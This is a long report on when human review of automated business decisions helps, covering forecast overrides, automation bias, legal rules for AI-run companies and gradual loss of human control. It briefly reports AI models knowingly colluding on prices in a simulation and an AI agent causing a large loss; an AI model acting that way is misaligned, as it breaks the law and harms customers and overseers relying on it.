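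Replacing nearly all work is still a forecast. Models have improved quickly, but AI-run businesses and highly automated factories still employ people.

The third premise matters most for oversight, and the evidence for it is mixed so far. Amazon's automated buying supports it, but Tesla's retreat from automation and the classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues count against it. Competition currently rewards some kinds of oversight.

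That could change if software gets better at the decisions and people do not. The effect would depend on how much oversight costs. Suppose a distributor's profit is 3 percent of sales, and human checks cost it 0.2 percent of sales. It could probably survive losing that fifteenth of its profit. But it probably wouldn't survive if its customers' agents refused to wait for a person and took a third of their orders elsewhere. The premise is therefore much more plausible where firms win business by being fast, as in share trading, than where a firm can review a supplier contract overnight.

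*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This seems a fair challenge, especially to the fourth premise. Mass unemployment would leave firms with fewer customers and probably provoke a political backlash, and either could slow automation long before people became powerless.

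### Could people still stop it?

Owners are an important obstacle to a production web. If a company keeps adding factories but never benefits its shareholders, they can replace its management or software. The law helps them, because AI systems were not legal persons in any of the places covered by BCG's 2025 survey. Amazon's leaders showed this kind of control in 2019, when they stopped and then restored suppliers' orders. But owners protect their own interests. If they keep control and everyone else loses their wages, most people could still end up with little influence.

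Customers can refuse to buy, which gives them indirect leverage even over firms that trade mostly with each other, as long as household spending drives demand. The pricing experiments show a weakness in this leverage, since customers can't punish an expensive seller by switching if its competitors' agents have settled on similar prices. Customers also need an income to have this leverage.

Regulators have stronger tools, especially when a rule covers everyone. A firm that pauses its own trading in a crash might lose money to its rivals, but an exchange that pauses all trading puts no firm at a disadvantage. A rule requiring human approval of certain decisions could work the same way. Kulveit and colleagues favour such rules but expect them to be mostly a stopgap, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. Countries would also have to coordinate,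 or business could move to the ones with the least strict rules.

Another hope is that well-aligned systems, which do what their owners really want, would warn those owners of danger. An automated chief executive that saw its company heading for disaster could tell the board, and the boards of many companies could then ask their governments for a common rule. This is a serious objection to Critch's story, in which nobody notices the problem until late even though the companies use a lot of very capable software.

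However, a board could believe the warning and still have no good response. If regular meetings with people slow the company down, the board may tell the software to stop holding them, even if it wants every other board to keep them. Competition law can make it risky for companies to negotiate an agreement to keep the meetings. The warning would help only if somebody with authority over all the firms received it and acted.

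Today's models are also unreliable at giving such warnings. Fable 5 and Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing was illegal but did it anyway. However, the simulation gave them no human manager to consult. A better test would give each agent a manager to write to, make collusion profitable, and count how often the agents report it to their managers.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to check whether people are losing influence in the economy, such as tracking how much money AI systems spend unsupervised and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. For a production web, it would also help to measure how much automated firms sell to each other and how much they sell to people. A rising share of sales between automated firms would not prove that anything was wrong, since steelmakers have always sold mostly to other companies. It would be more worrying if owners and regulators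 also could no longer explain what those sales were for.

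## Does human review make automated decisions better?

Rules that require human approval, like those Kulveit and colleagues favour, protect people only if the person who approves makes better decisions than the software would alone. In studies of real companies, employees who could change the software's decisions raised profits in some cases and lowered them in others. They did best where they probably knew something that the software did not.

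### Sixty thousand forecasts

Demand forecasting offers some of the best evidence, because companies keep the software's forecast, the planner's revision and the actual sales. A program predicts next month's sales from past sales, and the planner raises or lowers the figure if she thinks it is wrong, perhaps because a promotion is coming. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer.

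At the manufacturers, the planners' changes improved accuracy a little, cutting the average error by 3.6 percentage points, according to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007). Large changes usually helped, while small ones did almost nothing and sometimes made the forecast worse. Fildes and Goodwin think planners make a large change only when they have a good reason, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Many small changes seemed intended to show that somebody was doing the job.

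Lowering a forecast helped much more than raising it. More than a third of the manufacturers' upward changes were in the wrong direction, with sales coming in below the software's original forecast. The researchers blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing tend to encourage. They calculate that if the manufacturers had made only the downward changes, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6.

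That figure probably makes a ban look better than it would be, because percentage errors can be much larger for high forecasts than for low ones. If a shop sells 100 units, a forecast of 300 is 200 percent too high, but no forecast can be more than 100 percent too low. A company that loses customers whenever a shelf is empty may worry more about low forecasts. Still, the number of changes that went the wrong way doesn't depend on how error is measured.

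The retailer's planners doubled the average error, from 32 to 65 percent, when they raised forecasts. But the researchers found that these planners were often estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, rather than the most likely sales. The oat milk shop would be doing the same if it recorded its stock target of 75 cartons as its forecast, instead of 60. The comparison is therefore unfair to the planners, but the confusion could still be expensive, because a colleague who reads 75 as a sales forecast may add a second buffer.

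The retailer also supplied most of the data. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the working paper behind the study, lists about 66,000 forecasts, of which only about 10,000 came from the manufacturers. Those 10,000 are still plenty for the findings on size and direction.

### Overrides at car-parts retailers

A more accurate forecast does not always earn more money, so the best evidence comes from experiments that measured profit. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software recommended which parts to drop from which shops, and its merchants, who manage the product range, could overrule it and keep them. For each of about 4,400 parts, the company followed the software's recommendation in about 15 percent of the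 shops, chosen at random, and the merchant's decision in the rest.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average, but they raised profits on parts whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining parts. This is probably because a new part has little sales history for the software to use, while a merchant may know which cars it fits and how many of them are on the road. For a part that has been on sale for ten years, the software's data already covers most of what the merchant knows.

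A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite average result. In Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants could change the sales forecast that went into the inventory program, but the program still did the calculations that followed. Profits were 4.92 percent higher than when the program ran without the merchants. This division of work, in which the merchant supplies news and the program does the arithmetic, may explain the different result, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments also involved different decisions.

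Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by the gross margin each had earned and found that the top tenth accounted for 66 percent of the benefit from the merchants' changes, and the top fifth for 97 percent. In three of the lower-margin groups, the program did better without them. But the merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five established products. They could have left most of these alone with almost no loss.

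#### How good does a reviewer have to be?

The same researchers work out when changes to a forecast make it more accurate. Let ε be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let η be the merchant's change. The error after the change is ε + η, and its variance is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The second term, var(η), is never negative, so changing forecasts adds noise. Leaving aside any consistent bias, the changes help only if they offset the software's errors enough to outweigh that noise, which requires cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

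Suppose the software's forecasts are always 10 units too high or 10 too low, equally often, and a merchant adjusts each one by 10. If she picks the right direction, the error disappears. If she picks the wrong one, it doubles to 20. The squared error is then 0 or 400, compared with 100 if she does nothing, so she has to be right three times in four to keep the average from rising. A merchant who is right 60 percent of the time knows something about the market, but her adjustments still raise the average squared error from 100 to 160.

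The merchants in the experiment were good enough. Their changes added about 2,360 to the variance but offset about 4,130.

Other managers have done less well. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues studied one product category at a car-parts retailer, where managers overrode 48 percent of the software's recommendations on which parts to stock. Needless overrides made up 38 percent of all decisions, so roughly four in five overrides were probably mistakes. In another 10 percent of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation they might have improved. Their judgement was most valuable for new parts and parts with volatile demand, which fits the results on growing products.

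*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a dissertation that includes a randomised field experiment, found that software imitating a salesperson's pricing earned more than the salesperson in most cases, largely because it was more consistent. However, people were better at pricing uncommon products and dealing with unfamiliar clients.

### People, AI and both together

Researchers have run many more experiments outside supply chains. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. That gap is small, about the difference between the 50th and 41st percentiles.

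The result depended heavily on who was better to start with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One experiment found both patterns with the same set-up:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
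| Identifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. The type of task mattered too. When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They did significantly better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, and there was some sign that they outperformed the better of the two.

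This weakens the usual case for review, since firms mostly automate a decision because the software is better at it. But in tasks like these, the person sees the same photo or hotel review as the AI. A buyer who has just heard that a supplier's factory is on strike may know something the software doesn't, so we can infer little about her from the average.

#### Do newer models change the pattern?

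The same pattern appears with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier study. Again, human-AI combinations beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of human or AI alone, by 0.35. The estimated shortfall is larger than in the earlier study, but the margins of error overlap too much to conclude that it grew.

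Only 171 of the update's 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, because most studies compare people who have AI with people who don't. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage. The most useful finding for a firm is that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but other features of those studies could explain this correlation.

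Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, show that combining human answers with a model's can improve accuracy very little. They gave GPT-5 mini and several hundred online participants questions that ranged from science to spotting deception. For each question, a program then chose either the model's answer or the people's, depending on how confident each was. The chosen answers were right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 percent for the model alone.

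People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. Always choosing the better of the two answers could therefore have raised the score to about 78 percent, but the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did little to identify those questions. The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7. The gain came mainly from questions where one of the suggestions was correct, so people had become better at agreeing with the model, which does little to catch its mistakes.

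GPT-5 mini is well behind the best models of late 2026, and the participants were not specialists. Experts would presumably catch more errors, but a stronger model would make fewer.

The classroom inventory game run by Baek and colleagues is the main exception and the closest to a firm's real decisions. People with the final say outdid the language model. They also improved on the plain ordering formula, raising its profit score from 0.376 to 0.466. They caught lost deliveries and ordered fewer blazers in summer. Depending on the product, at least 30 to 60 percent of the participants did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone, but the average gain by this measure was statistically clear for only one of the three products.

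The advantage may not last, because newer models are also better at the kind of reasoning needed to notice lost deliveries and summer weather. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has overtaken human experts on many bounded, well-specified tasks, but that people remain measurably better at staying reliable over long projects, dealing with truly new situations and knowing how sure to be.

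### Why reviewers miss mistakes

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In an error of commission, a buyer approves a bad order because the software proposed it. In an error of omission, the buyer misses an empty shelf because no alarm went off.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military that attributes this bias to how people divide their attention. If software gets 999 out of 1,000 orders right, a buyer who checks every order carefully spends almost all that effort confirming good ones. She therefore has good reason to turn her attention elsewhere, and isn't simply being lazy if she does.

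*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault. People readily noticed faults that made a test fail. When the code passed the tests anyway, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Many ran checks, but the checks were too general to reveal the problem. A firm therefore can't judge its reviewers by how active they are on screen or how confident they say they are.

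A clearer display may not make human review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking an agent's work and found that people located errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

Many reviewers also have too little time. The four forecasters at the retailer in Fildes and Goodwin's study had to make more than 26,000 forecasts each week, which left about 22 seconds per forecast if each of them worked 40 hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any failure reveals it. Fatigue then affects which decisions get attention. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that managers in review meetings tend to adjust the forecasts they see first and approve the later ones with little scrutiny.

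#### The ironies of automation

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described how software leaves people the hardest cases while taking over the routine work that teaches them to handle those cases. More time would not fix this problem. Suppose a buyer used to place 100 orders a day and software now places 97 of them. The remaining three are the strangest, and after a year she may no longer have a feel for what a normal order looks like. If the software breaks down, she has to place all 100 again.

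Better software erodes people's skills further because it fails less often and gives them less practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents already have this effect on the people who supervise them, and that even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

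Most of this evidence comes from programmers, students and other professions rather than from people who order stock, and some of it is people's own impressions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors and keeping up their skills in the work itself. This is cheap enough for a firm to try without waiting for proof. For example, a buyer could place the orders for a few products by hand each month before seeing the software's figures.

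### Rare, large losses

Average accuracy or profit is a poor guide to the failures that firms most want a reviewer to catch. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention a fault that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Even a shopkeeper who was bad at choosing between £11.50 and £12 would have recognised £0.01 as a mistake.

A trial can easily miss the value of reviewers who prevent rare, expensive failures. Suppose reviewers cost a firm $2,000 a week in wages and slightly worse ordinary orders. Once every two years, on average, a software fault threatens a loss of $1 million, and the reviewers have an even chance of stopping it. Review then costs $104,000 a year and saves an average of $250,000. But a 12-week trial has only about a one in nine chance of including a fault, and without one, review would appear to lose money.

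The doubtful assumption in this calculation is that a reviewer has an even chance of stopping the fault. People are worst at noticing rare errors, and some failures, like the one at Knight Capital, happen too fast for anyone to stop them early. A minimum price in the software would have caught the £0.01 listings more reliably than a person could. The case for human review is stronger for rare errors that nobody thought to write a rule about but that anyone would recognize as absurd, such as ordering eggs for a café without a stove.

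### When review helps

Private information is the most important condition, and a firm can test for it by asking reviewers to write down a reason for every change, as Fildes and Goodwin recommend. A planner who writes "promotion starts Monday" is adding a fact the software lacks, but one who writes "looks low" is probably reacting to noise. People easily invent explanations for random movements in sales, so a colleague should be able to check the reason.

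Reviewers also need time to form their own view before the software influences it. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, people over-rely on the software less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explaining the recommendation helps when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch, but otherwise it can make people trust the answer more. Deciding first takes much longer than pressing "approve", so a firm could do it for a new supplier contract but could hardly do it for every carton of milk.

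Reviewers need to be able to reject the system's decisions in practice. Zillow's analysts saw that its offers were too high but could not remove the amount the system added. Even where the software allows an override, pressure can stop people from using it. Hosseini Dolatabad's *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* notes that employees may follow a recommendation because disagreeing feels professionally risky. Others disagree for the wrong reasons. At the retailer that Choi and colleagues studied, some shops had independent owners who worried about cash and suspected that the software was a sales ploy. When managers overrode a recommendation for these shops, they chose to stock less 37 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the company's own shops, and their decisions were worse as a result.

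Finally, reviewers need to learn how their past overrides turned out, but few do. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69 percent of companies said they recorded their reasons for changing forecasts, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Even good records may not be enough. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, which the 2006 working paper describes, people kept changing forecasts even though a screen showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. A firm may have to take away the right to override where overrides keep losing money.

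To judge an override fairly, a firm has to know what would have happened without it. A merchant who keeps a part on the shelf can see what the part earned, but not what the space would have earned without it. A car-parts retailer found out by following its software, without overrides, in a random 15 percent of its shops. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, good oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces, and a random comparison like this is one of the few ways to measure those risks.

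## Why do firms keep people responsible for automated operations?

A firm may still need people in charge even if its reviewers do nothing to improve its orders. Someone has to sign contracts, answer to a court and compensate anyone the firm harms. Managers also disagree about goals in ways that no formula can settle. Most of these are reasons to give a person authority over the system, but few are reasons to have someone approve every order.

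### The person at the top

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, every director of a corporation must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a program. Delaware was the legal home of 68 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, in 2022, according to the law firm Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026). British law requires at least one director to be a natural person but allows the others to be companies.

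In 2014, a venture capital firm claimed to have appointed a program named Vital to its board. Vital reviewed research on drugs for age-related diseases and advised the firm on investments, but it had no vote, according to Business Law Today. A Delaware corporation could take the same advice but could not make the program a director. Nevada also requires a company's officers, such as its president, to be natural persons, while California's law is less clear, according to The National Law Review.

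These rules leave a lot of room for automation. Delaware requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors don't have to make operating decisions themselves. A single director could probably leave all the ordering, pricing and scheduling to software, as long as she supervised the company. Business Law Today warns boards not to hand over their essential management functions.

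Directors also have a personal interest in keeping human experts. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen outside experts, but it does not list software. A court might treat an AI agent's analysis as a company record, but a director who had relied on a consultant would have a stronger defense.

### A company with no members

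Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already allows a company to operate with nobody in charge. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost any way they like in a private operating agreement. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested an LLC without members as a legal structure for autonomous software. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

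1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software determines.
3. She transfers the software's equipment and any rights over it to the company.
4. She leaves the company, which now has no members.

The company could still own property, sign contracts and sue, but only the software would decide when it did.

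The difficult step is for all of an LLC's members to leave, because in the more than twenty states whose laws follow a common model, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2019) points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the operating agreement can change this. New York allows 180 days or another period set in the agreement.

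Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, objects that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company with no members stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only where the context doesn't require otherwise, and that the same law provides for companies that have lost their last member. Bayern seems right that such a company can exist for a while, but a judge could easily decide that legislators meant to give it time to find a new member, rather than let it run without one forever. Bayern relies on the wording of the statutes rather than a court ruling on such a company, so the question remains open.

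He also suggests ways around an unfavourable ruling. Two LLCs could each be the other's only member. Or a founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no. At most 980 could then vote yes, so nobody could overrule the software. Only one state would have to allow such a company, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of its home state.

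LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, thinks companies without human controllers would be dangerous. He expects them to do best in crime, because they would be harder to catch than people and impossible to punish. State governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones had no human in control. Bayern's own remark that a founder could give the state a false member's name supports this worry.

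The arrangement has little appeal for an ordinary business, though. A founder who leaves the company gives up a member's claim to its profits. Software that did not know how to hire a lawyer could lose lawsuits by default. People would still have to set the company up. Government Technology reported that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there by itself because of the "human touches" in the state's rules.

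### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware is considering a less extreme version, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), and legislators may take up the bill in January 2027. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company that an AI agent manages from day to day and that can own property, take on debts and sue. Its single member, a person or an organisation, must provide enough capital and is liable for the company's debts only if it fails to do so or uses the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, the firm leading the project with the state.

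The proposal would still involve many people. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would set up a committee with ten voting members to decide who may join a temporary trial. An applicant must name an individual as its contact, open its records to audits, promptly report adverse events, and swear that it can terminate its agent. Only organisations could join the trial, and a corporation that applied would need human directors.

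The main dispute is over who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose an AIC has $200,000, sells spoiled milk and owes its customers $1 million. The customers can collect only $200,000 unless they can show that the member provided too little capital or broke the law. An ordinary LLC would shield its owner in much the same way. But an ordinary company has a human manager, while a program manages the AIC. Customers might also be able to sue a human manager whose own carelessness had harmed them, and a prosecutor could charge one who had lied to them.

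Law professor David Hoffman is worried about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *Delaware pursues AI-run companies initiative amid reports of agents going rogue*. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state wants to define who is liable, not shield anyone from liability. James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, was concerned enough to demand documents from Delaware, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*.

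Fasken summarises another criticism, that managers behave well partly because they could lose their job, reputation or freedom, and a program faces none of these risks. Corporate liability also often depends on what somebody knew or intended. The draft deals with this through presumptions about the AI's knowledge, but their practical effect is uncertain.

Supporters argue that AI-run commerce is coming anyway and would otherwise move offshore, where no court could reach it. This is a decent argument for requiring AI-run businesses to keep logs and identify themselves, but a weaker one for the liability shield, because a state could demand the same logs from ordinary companies. Delaware also has a financial motive, since company fees and taxes provide about a third of its revenue.

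Other states are moving in the opposite direction. At least nine legislatures have introduced or passed bills declaring that AI systems can't be conscious, be legal persons or have moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted such laws, and Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2.

### Where the law requires oversight

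Company law requires people at the top of a firm. A few other laws require them to oversee particular automated systems.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Employers and other users must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Except for some uses of biometric identification, Article 14 does not require a person to confirm each result, so a human on the loop could often be enough.

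The high-risk list includes software for recruiting workers, assigning tasks based on their behavior or personal traits, monitoring their performance, and deciding on promotion or dismissal. It does not include ordinary stock ordering. At a café like the one the agent Mona runs in Stockholm, the rules would probably cover hiring a barista but not ordering eggs.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into machinery and other products that already have their own safety rules.

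The SEC adopted a stricter rule for American share trading in 2010, two years before Knight Capital's failure. Its market access rule applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let their customers do so. These brokers must have automatic checks that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. Each broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify them every year.

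The market access rule suits fast automation better than requiring human approval would, because a chief executive has time to check whether the firm has a working limit before signing a certificate. A firm can have a limit that isn't connected to anything, as Knight did, so the signature is useful only if somebody tests the controls.

Neither law would require anyone to oversee the oat milk shop's orders. Food safety and contract law still apply to the shop, but it could let its software reorder milk without anyone checking the orders. Firms that keep people involved in routine ordering therefore mostly do so for their own reasons.

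### Goals that departments dispute

Departments often want different things from the same system. Suppose the oat milk shop belongs to a chain. The sales department thinks that a customer who finds an empty shelf may never come back, and adds $3 to the $1.90 of profit lost on each missing carton. The finance department thinks the cost of holding a carton is 30 cents, not 10, because some milk spoils. The ratio p/(p + h), which sets the acceptable risk of running out, gives very different answers:

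| Whose costs | Profit lost per missing carton | Cost of holding a carton | Chance of covering demand | Safety stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $4.90 | $0.10 | 98% | about 18 cartons |
| Finance | $1.90 | $0.30 | 86% | about 10 cartons |

Software can calculate either buffer, and better data on returning customers and spoiled milk would narrow the gap between the two. But a manager above both departments still has to decide how much the chain should value its reputation compared with its cash this year, because that can't be determined from the data. The manager may decide differently when money is short.

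Cohen, Dai and colleagues (2026) expect questions about responsibility to become more important as AI improves. In *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a statement drawing on 42 researchers, practitioners and technology leaders, they argue that even if AI nearly eliminated forecast errors and poor coordination, firms would still have to decide who chooses the objective and who is accountable when an autonomous system fails.

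This is expert opinion, and many of the contributors work in a field that would benefit if firms took the advice. Their view that AI agents are far from ready for high-stakes decisions in messy supply chains may also soon be out of date. The point about goals should remain true for longer, because even a more capable agent would need somebody to settle the dispute between sales and finance.

When a goal is badly chosen, people may not notice the damage it causes. Hosseini Dolatabad describes research on fast fashion, in which companies respond quickly to trends and so have fewer unsold clothes. To stay that flexible, they may hold more fabric and half-finished goods, some of which go to waste. A system that counted only unsold clothes would record a success without counting this waste.

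### Knowledge, trust and insurance

Staff also know things that aren't in the system. Store managers often change the work schedules that software produces, and research cited by Cohen and colleagues links these changes to higher labour productivity. Managers seem to have the biggest advantage with new employees, about whom the software has little data. Many final schedules also break the availability limits recorded in the system, because managers know which limits employees are willing to bend.

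Managers' changes to the schedule may not have caused the higher productivity, since better managers may make more changes. A firm could also ask employees to enter their preferences directly, perhaps by chatting with an AI agent. Managers would then have less need to correct the schedule, though some employees may be unwilling to tell a computer which colleague they dislike.

Even when software has all the facts, people still have a role in building trust. JD.com used AI to explain its forecasts to managers before deploying them widely, because managers were more likely to adopt forecasts they understood. Suppliers also need some assurance. A dairy asked to buy a second bottling machine for one customer will probably want a promise from someone with the authority to keep it. In 2019, Amazon's small suppliers received automated replies that were of little use to them.

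Insurance could push firms in the same direction. An insurer has to estimate how often an agent will make a costly mistake and how large the loss could be. If an agent can place 20 orders a day of up to $5,000 each, and a person must approve anything larger, the agent can't commit the firm to more than $100,000 a day on its own. Without the limit, a single order with a misplaced decimal point could exceed that. Requiring approval may make the risk easier to insure even if the person rarely catches an error, because it limits what the agent can spend alone. Critics of Delaware's AIC have asked whether the state should also require insurance or a guarantee from a parent company, since a company with no money can't compensate the people it harms.

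Many firms also want to keep people who could run the operation by hand or notice when the software is wrong, but their hiring plans may make this harder. SupplyChainBrain's *How Supply Chains Can Responsibly Implement Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 55 percent of the 509 supply-chain leaders in a Gartner survey expected AI agents to reduce their need for entry-level staff. Senior buyers learned the work by placing orders as beginners, so a firm that stops hiring beginners may have nobody able to supervise its agents fifteen years from now.

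It is hard to tell which of these reasons matters most in practice. Some of the approvals that executives described to McDaniel may disappear once companies fix their data, but the disputes over goals and the need for someone to sign will remain.

### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a person responsible can be unfair to that person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

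One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, largely because the autopilot usually did it, and they had to take over just when the speed sensors had failed.

A buyer who must approve 1,000 orders a day is in a similar position. If one proves ruinous, she is on record as having approved it. Zillow's analysts were in nearly the same position, because the company judged them partly on the accuracy of their valuations even though they could not remove the amount its system added.

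Blame can also make oversight worse. In experiments cited by Cohen and colleagues, managers were more likely to blame people for rejecting an AI's advice, even when those people were right. An employee who wants to protect herself then has reason to approve everything the AI recommends, and if she does, her review is of no use to the firm.

The best reply is to give responsibility to whoever controls the system. A SupplyChainBrain article by a technology consultancy executive argues that the head of supply chain is responsible for every outcome, whether a person or a model made the decision. The head of supply chain may understand the software no better than the buyer does, but can pay for better checks, hire more reviewers or turn the system off. The market access rule likewise requires certification from the chief executive rather than a trader.

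Victims can also be compensated without blaming an employee, because a company usually has to honour its contracts and pay for harm that its staff cause at work. Andon Labs, for example, is the formal employer of Luna's workers and guarantees their wages. An individual can still deserve blame. Elish's objection does not excuse the buyer if she ignored a clear warning and had enough time and the power to cancel the order.

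### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green makes a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies expect. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use and letting officials and vendors avoid responsibility for it. An agency that would never let a poor algorithm decide alone may accept it if the vendor promises human review.

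Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would be able to review the agency's case.

His argument about governments applies less to a firm's stock orders. A shop that buys too much milk pays for most of the mistake itself, so it has a good reason to find out whether its reviewers help. The argument applies much more to software that screens job applicants or recommends dismissals, where workers bear much of the harm from mistakes and the firm may never learn that it rejected the wrong person.

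Evidence that some reviewers help, such as the merchants who raised profits at a spare-parts chain, partly answers Green. So does the fact that a reviewer can do more than catch errors. A worker who loses her job can explain her side to a human manager, who may know that the bus was late or the rota was wrong. But this only helps if the manager can change the decision.

Article 14 partly addresses Green's criticism by requiring that overseers be able to override the system and stay aware of automation bias. But awareness is a weak remedy. An employer might train its reviewers and give them an override button, yet never measure whether they catch mistakes. It could test this by slipping a few unjustified dismissals into the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve.

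## How can oversight work when nobody can check every decision?

A firm can have someone review every dismissal because it makes few of them. It can't do the same for thousands of daily orders, but it can choose which decisions people check, limit the damage that the others can do, and use software to look for problems.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that software proposes an order. Let p be the chance that the order is wrong, L the loss if a wrong order goes out, c the chance that a reviewer catches the error in time, and C the cost of the review. Without review, the firm expects to lose p × L. With review, it still loses p × L × (1 − c) to the errors she misses, and it also pays C. Review is therefore worthwhile when

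p × L × c > C

Here are two orders, with a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors:

| Order | Chance of error | Loss | Most the firm should pay for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.5% | £200 | £0.60 |
| Large | 2% | £50,000 | £600 |

Review costs a firm money through wages, mistakes and delay. A reviewer who costs £30 an hour and spends one minute on the routine order costs the firm 50p. If she also spoils one good order in 200, at £20 a time, that adds about 10p. At about 60p in total, the check only breaks even, and it loses money if the delay costs anything. The large order would justify hours of her time, unless the delay cost the firm a lot.

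Catching an error counts only if it happens before the damage is done. Someone watching the coding agent at PocketOS would have had almost no chance of catching the error in time (c close to zero), so watching would have been worth almost nothing even though the loss was huge.

Planting errors also lets a firm estimate c, the reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is about 60 percent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent.

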